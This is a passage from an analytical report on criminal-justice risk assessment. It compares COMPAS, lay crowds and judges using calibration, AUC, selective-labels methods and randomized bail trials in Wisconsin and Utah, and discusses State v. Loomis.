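Bansak doubts that recalibration would work well here because some groups of defendants with a larger share of "yes" votes reoffended less often than groups with a smaller share. The problem was worse when participants knew the defendant's race. Ordinary recalibration adjusts the probabilities but keeps defendants in the same order, so it can't correct these reversals. Bansak acknowledges, however, that the reversals may be partly noise. Dividing 1,000 people into ten groups puts about 100 in each, and chance alone typically moves the reoffending rate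 of a group that size by about five percentage points.

A rough calculation suggests that recalibration would remove most of the crowd's disadvantage. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves of equal width, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the crowd's AUC of 0.709 would have a Brier score of about 0.22. One with an AUC of 0.74, like that of the models on the original defendants, would score about 0.21. The rest of the disadvantage would remain because recalibration does not improve ranking. Pollanen formally proves this limit.

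However, recalibrating the votes requires data on past defendants with known outcomes, and anyone who has such data can fit a logistic regression to it. The regression then gives a probability for each new defendant with almost no further work, since 20 people don't have to read the case. For an agency that needs probabilities, this practical advantage is probably a better argument for models than the difference in Brier scores.

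### New models and COMPAS

In the reanalysis, Bansak compared the participants with models he had built, and took no position on the criticisms of COMPAS. He did not try to convert COMPAS deciles into probabilities, which would be necessary to calculate a Brier score for COMPAS. The new models also had the advantage of local data, which COMPAS lacked.

A model that is well calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another. ProPublica included some reoffenders in its file by mistake, which raised the base rate of recidivism from 36 to 45 percent. Bansak trained and tested models on that file, so they looked well calibrated. On the corrected file, a logistic regression fitted to the original data would overstate risk by about nine percentage points on average. An agency that adopts a model has to check the model's probabilities against local outcomes and repeat the check as crime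 and policing change.

The results support Bansak's objection to Dressel and Farid's sweeping conclusion about algorithmic prediction. Dressel and Farid's two-feature model produces probabilities, but they reported mainly its yes-or-no accuracy. Age and prior record mattered most in Bansak's models too, followed by the charge. Statistical prediction can therefore be useful even if, as in the 2018 study, only a few facts help.

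A Brier score of 0.21 is also close to 0.25, the score for giving every defendant a probability of 50 percent. These models rarely gave a probability near 0 or 100 percent because the seven facts seldom justify one. If a judge required a risk of at least 75 percent before detaining anyone, few defendants would qualify. A calibrated model's probabilities mostly show how uncertain it is whether a defendant will reoffend.

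### The AUC of a crowd and of one person

Dressel and Farid's AUC of about 0.71 also comes from vote shares, so it measures the performance of groups of 20. Individual participants answered only yes or no, and the AUC for such answers is the average of the share of reoffenders who got a "yes" and the share of non-reoffenders who got a "no". For a typical participant, who was 62 percent accurate, the AUC is about 0.62 because nearly half the defendants reoffended. It is 0.67 for the majority vote and 0.709 when defendants are ranked by the exact number of "yes" votes.

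Pooling has this effect because it breaks ties and averages out individual quirks. Suppose 70 percent of people would say "yes" about defendant A, who reoffends, and 50 percent would say "yes" about defendant B, who does not. One participant says "yes" to A and "no" to B 35 percent of the time, does the reverse 15 percent of the time, and gives both the same answer otherwise. If ties count as half, this participant ranks the pair correctly 60 percent of the time. Pooling the answers of twenty participants raises that to about 90 percent. If B had reoffended instead of A, the pooled ranking would have been wrong about 90 percent of the time, so pooling helps only because the participants' shared impressions are right more often than wrong.

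Lin and colleagues asked participants for probabilities, so they could calculate each person's AUC and average them. They point out that the earlier AUC of 0.71 reflects the "wisdom of the crowd", which often exceeds what its members achieve on average. Comparing it with the 0.70 of COMPAS therefore shows how the tool performs against 20 people together. The AUCs in the replication are a better guide to how well one layperson ranks defendants.

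### An AUC of 0.70 as a standard

The AUC standard of 0.70 that equivant cited in defense of COMPAS has a basis in the research literature. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistency in criminal justice risk tools, credits the researchers Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque with defining 0.70 or more as "adequate." An AUC of 0.70 is also ordinary compared with other instruments. Pollanen cites a review of 19 instruments with a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and a validation of the Public Safety Assessment that found 0.64 to 0.66.

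There is no agreed standard for a good AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues collected reports on risk tools used by government and found conflicting standards in them, sometimes even within criminal justice. Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, argue that the AUC remains valuable and that many of the complaints about it apply to any measure used alone. But they say that a general threshold such as 0.7 is rarely advisable, and they recommend adding a measure of calibration where the probabilities matter.

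The AUC of 0.70 shows that COMPAS ranks defendants considerably better than chance and about as well as other tools. It doesn't show that COMPAS ranks them better than people can, since the pooled participants also passed the supposed standard. It also doesn't establish that scores mean the same thing for different groups. The US Justice Department has used nearly equal AUCs to argue that PATTERN, its risk tool for federal prisons, is racially neutral. But halving every score in one racial group would leave the AUC within that group unchanged while making its members appear half as risky.

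AUC is also a poor guide to how often a "high-risk" label is right. Pollanen estimates from ProPublica's data that the COMPAS label for high violent risk applies to 39.6 percent of defendants who go on to commit a violent offense and 9.2 percent of those who don't. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 defendants (3 percent) were later arrested for violence, the label would correctly flag 12 and wrongly flag about 89, so it would be right about 12 percent of the time. In the Broward data, where Pollanen puts the violent base rate at 17.3 percent, the label is right 47 percent of the time. The two rates may differ elsewhere, but for any given pair of rates, the label is right less often when violence is rarer.

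Helmus and Babchishin (2017), in *Primer on Risk Assessment and the Statistics Used to Evaluate Its Accuracy*, consider such figures inappropriate for judging risk scales because they often reflect the base rate more than the scale. That is a good reason not to rank two instruments by hit rates from different places. But for a judge deciding whether to jail someone, the rarity of violence matters as much as the quality of the scale. The judge could not tell from an AUC of 0.70 that roughly seven of every eight people with the label would not be arrested for violence.

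## Judges, risk scores and the combination of the two

A judge, rather than COMPAS or a panel of survey participants, makes the decision in court, so the practical question is whether judges decide better when they also see a score. They could, if people notice things that a score misses and know when to overrule it.

### Combining the participants with COMPAS

In the 2018 data, the participants' pooled predictions and those of COMPAS were about equally accurate but differed for nearly a third of the defendants. Tan and colleagues calculated that someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for either alone.

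To see where COMPAS and the participants differed, Tan's group trained models to predict the scores and the votes from the facts about each defendant. Prior convictions mattered most for both, followed by age. The participants gave more weight than COMPAS to prior convictions and to whether the charge was a felony. They also predicted reoffending more readily. They correctly identified 68 percent of the reoffenders and 64 percent of the non-reoffenders, compared with 62 and 69 percent for COMPAS.

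Showing participants the defendant's race shifted their votes slightly. After Tan's group converted the votes to a 1-to-10 scale, white defendants scored 0.16 lower when race was shown, and Black defendants and those of other races scored 0.14 higher. Each shift is about a third of one vote out of 20, and some of it may be due to different participants voting with and without race shown.

The researchers then built hybrid models, mostly to settle cases where COMPAS and the participants disagreed. The models could use the facts about the defendant, some details about the participants, and one or both scores. The figures below are for participants who did not know the defendant's race.

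| Information used | AUC where the two disagreed |
|---|---|
| COMPAS score | 0.49 |
| Participants' votes | 0.56 |
| Facts | 0.52 |
| Facts and COMPAS score | 0.51 |
| Facts and participants' votes | 0.59 |
| Facts, votes and COMPAS score | 0.60 |

The low scores in the first two rows are partly due to how the researchers chose the cases. When two equally accurate forecasters give opposite answers, each is right about half the time. The hybrid was meant to do better, but adding COMPAS to the votes and facts improved the AUC by only 0.01, while results typically varied by 0.07 from one test group to the next. The best hybrid classified about 56 percent of the disputed cases correctly, averaged over reoffenders and non-reoffenders. At that rate, accuracy across all 1,000 defendants would be about 67 percent, no better than the published figure for the participants' votes.

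Tan's group suggests several reasons, including errors in the arrest records, the small number of disputed cases and the participants' lack of expertise. The most important seems to be that the participants had only seven facts, and both they and COMPAS relied heavily on the same two. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different information. A judge may have a police officer's account of the arrest or know that the defendant has just entered drug treatment, so the group recommends collecting predictions from judges in real cases.

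### The outcomes nobody sees

Judges' predictions are harder to evaluate than those of survey participants, whose answers had no effect on the defendants. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them reoffend. An algorithm would also release 80, but 10 of its 80 are people the judge jailed. Among the 70 whom both would release, 8 reoffend. The algorithm's total could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 18, compared with the judge's 12, depending on how many of the 10 jailed defendants would have reoffended. A researcher can't assume that those 10 would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the record doesn't include.

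Comparisons between judges and algorithms can be very uncertain because no one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated the share of bail judges in their study who did worse than an algorithm under two extreme assumptions, that all the detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble or that none would have. The share ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

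Researchers can narrow this range because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are on record, so a researcher can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of them for detention. If fewer of the remaining 80 reoffended than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

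### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges in this way to study bail decisions in New York City, comparing the judges' choices with a boosted-tree model's predictions. *Man and machine* notes that "crime" in the main analysis mostly meant failing to appear in court, so the predicted outcome was different from the one in the Broward studies.

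If judges ranked defendants accurately by risk, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. The stricter judges in New York did not do this, and judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report a simulation in which using the algorithm to decide whom to detain reduced crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. Their own study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, gives reasons to doubt that courts would achieve such gains.

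*Man and machine* also reports that a model trained to imitate the New York judges reduced crime more than the judges did. The model follows the judges' usual habits without their inconsistencies, much as pooling 20 votes removed individual quirks. If judges had departed from their habits mainly because they knew something useful about a case, the model should have done worse than they did. Judges' habits may be fairly simple. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites British research in which decision trees using only a few facts accurately reproduced judges' bail decisions.

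Another study of New York gives a more cautious estimate of how many judges predict badly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that "at least 20%" of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so the true share could be higher.

The New York simulation replaced judges with an algorithm, which is not how courts use these tools. It therefore shows how much decisions might improve, but not whether judges will make better ones when they see a score.

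### When judges overrule the score

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had a risk score. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The risk tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases and release in the rest. Judges detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. They overrode its recommendations in 18 percent of all cases.

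A judge may override a tool because the tool seems too strict in general, or because the judge disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only overrides of the second kind test the judge's ability to predict. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85 percent of defendants with a rule that released the 85 percent with the lowest scores.

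Such a rule would release some people whom the judge had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. They based the estimate on how misconduct varied with judges' leniency. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, 14 percent of those released by judges with an 80 percent release rate miss court or get arrested again, compared with 15 percent for judges with a 90 percent release rate. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimate of 16 percent for the whole group. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, but many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend it far. They got similar results when they extended the trend in other ways.

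On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The better judges used the defendants' records in much the same way as the others, but they seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in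 unrelated cases.

These findings bear on Farid's argument that experience gives judges something like the feedback his participants received. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Seeing the defendant in person probably made little difference either, because judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report sometimes included advice from a pretrial services officer, who could recommend overriding the tool. Officers did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

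The study is good evidence that human discretion can both add and destroy information, but a policy of trusting only the best judges would be hard to base on it, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The city had also developed the tool on local defendants and updated it several times, an advantage that COMPAS lacked in Broward County.

### Sentencing in Virginia

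Bail judges in that city had one legal aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct. At sentencing, a judge also considers how much punishment the defendant deserves, and may ignore an accurate score for reasons unrelated to prediction.

Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened after Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff led to a recommendation against jail or prison. People just below and just above the cutoff have almost the same risk, so a sharp difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges still followed fewer than half of the recommendations against jail or prison.

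The scores moved punishment from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants without changing the overall rate of incarceration. If this had helped judges incarcerate the defendants most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Introducing the tool raised the chance of incarceration for young defendants by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Virginia's judges were reluctant to count youth against a defendant, although age was one of the two features, along with prior convictions,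 that the two-feature model used to match COMPAS.

A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may understand the risk and still not want to jail a teenager. This possibility weakens the case that New York's judges predict badly. Angelova and colleagues tested for such motives by repeating their analysis within groups of defendants, including age groups. They found similar results, so other aims probably don't explain most of the poor overrides in the city they studied.

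In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In their simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

### Cover for a decision

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the risk. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more if they release someone who commits a crime than if they jail someone who would not have committed one. A low score gives a lenient judge some protection. This may explain why average sentences for sex offenders in Virginia became shorter after the state introduced a separate tool for them, even though the tool could only recommend longer sentences.

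In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a similar effect by comparing bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large criminal courts described using scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions.

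Judges who use risk scores selectively can widen racial disparities even if the score treats everyone alike. Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to research summarized in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities changed statewide. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there were more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

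### Randomized trials of showing the score

The most direct way to learn whether a score helps judges is to show it to them in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The data cover 1,891 first arrests in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, the point system that Wang and colleagues compared with COMPAS.

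Randomization gets around part of the selection problem. The share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail is unknown, but it is about the same in both groups. Suppose that when the judge has the score, 50 of every 100 people are released without bail and stay out of trouble, compared with 45 when the judge does not have it. Giving the judge the score has then spared about five people in every 100 unnecessary bail, although nobody can identify them.

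In the trial, the judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but did not make significantly fewer mistakes. Following the tool's recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The researchers conclude that the judge did better overall than the tool if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better.

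This study and the one from the mid-Atlantic city made different comparisons, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested how well judges and the tool ranked defendants. The Wisconsin researchers tested the tool's actual recommendations, which depended on a stricter cutoff for bail than the judge's. A tool can rank people well and still recommend too much bail. However, a stricter cutoff should also have led to fewer releases that ended in an arrest, and the trial did not detect a significant difference.

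Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama3, an openly available language model, to recommend bail or release from the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's. This result is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable, and it doesn't show how accurately Llama3 itself could have estimated the risk of a new arrest.

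*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges worked under conditions similar to those of the 2018 survey. They held no hearing and decided from the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history they chose to look up.

The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7 percent of the cases without a score, they set cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. With the score, the figure was 46.1 percent. The published shares imply that, among people the tool rated suitable for release, judges released about 20 percent without seeing its recommendation and about 28 percent after seeing it. The recommendation therefore had some influence, though judges still rejected it in most cases.

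Those rejections are hard to evaluate. In the cases without a score, judges gave cash bail to some of the people the tool would have released. Of these people, 14.0 percent had a new arrest within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those the judges released. The judges may have noticed signs of risk that the tool missed. Bail itself may also have raised the rate of new arrests, for example by keeping people in jail long enough to lose their jobs.

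Imai and colleagues use this possibility to criticize risk scores in general. A score estimates how likely a person is to be arrested if released, but a judge also needs to know how much bail would change that likelihood. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, some would be arrested either way, and for the rest bail would either prevent a crime or lead to one. Two defendants with the same 40 percent risk could therefore call for different decisions. Neither the COMPAS scores nor the participants' predictions in the 2018 study were meant to estimate the effect of bail.

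### *Loomis* and the judge's discretion

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but not to let a score determine the sentence. Eric Loomis had argued that relying on a secret formula violated the right to due process. The court answered that judges must use discretion in weighing the score "with respect to each individual defendant", a passage quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Indiana's highest court had taken a similar position in *Malenchik v. State* in 2010, trusting trial judges to give risk tools appropriate weight.

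The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood. It binds only that state's courts, and others may follow or reject it. Most places that use risk tools in bail hearings treat the recommendations as advice and generally cannot make judges follow them. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, this is one reason the tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention.

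Both state courts relied on judges to guard against misleading scores. That works only if judges can tell when a score is misleading. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about nine in ten judges could not do so well enough to improve on the tool. The finding may not apply to sentencing. When a sentencing judge departs from a score because the defendant is 19 or the crime deserves a lighter punishment, a later arrest doesn't prove the judge wrong.
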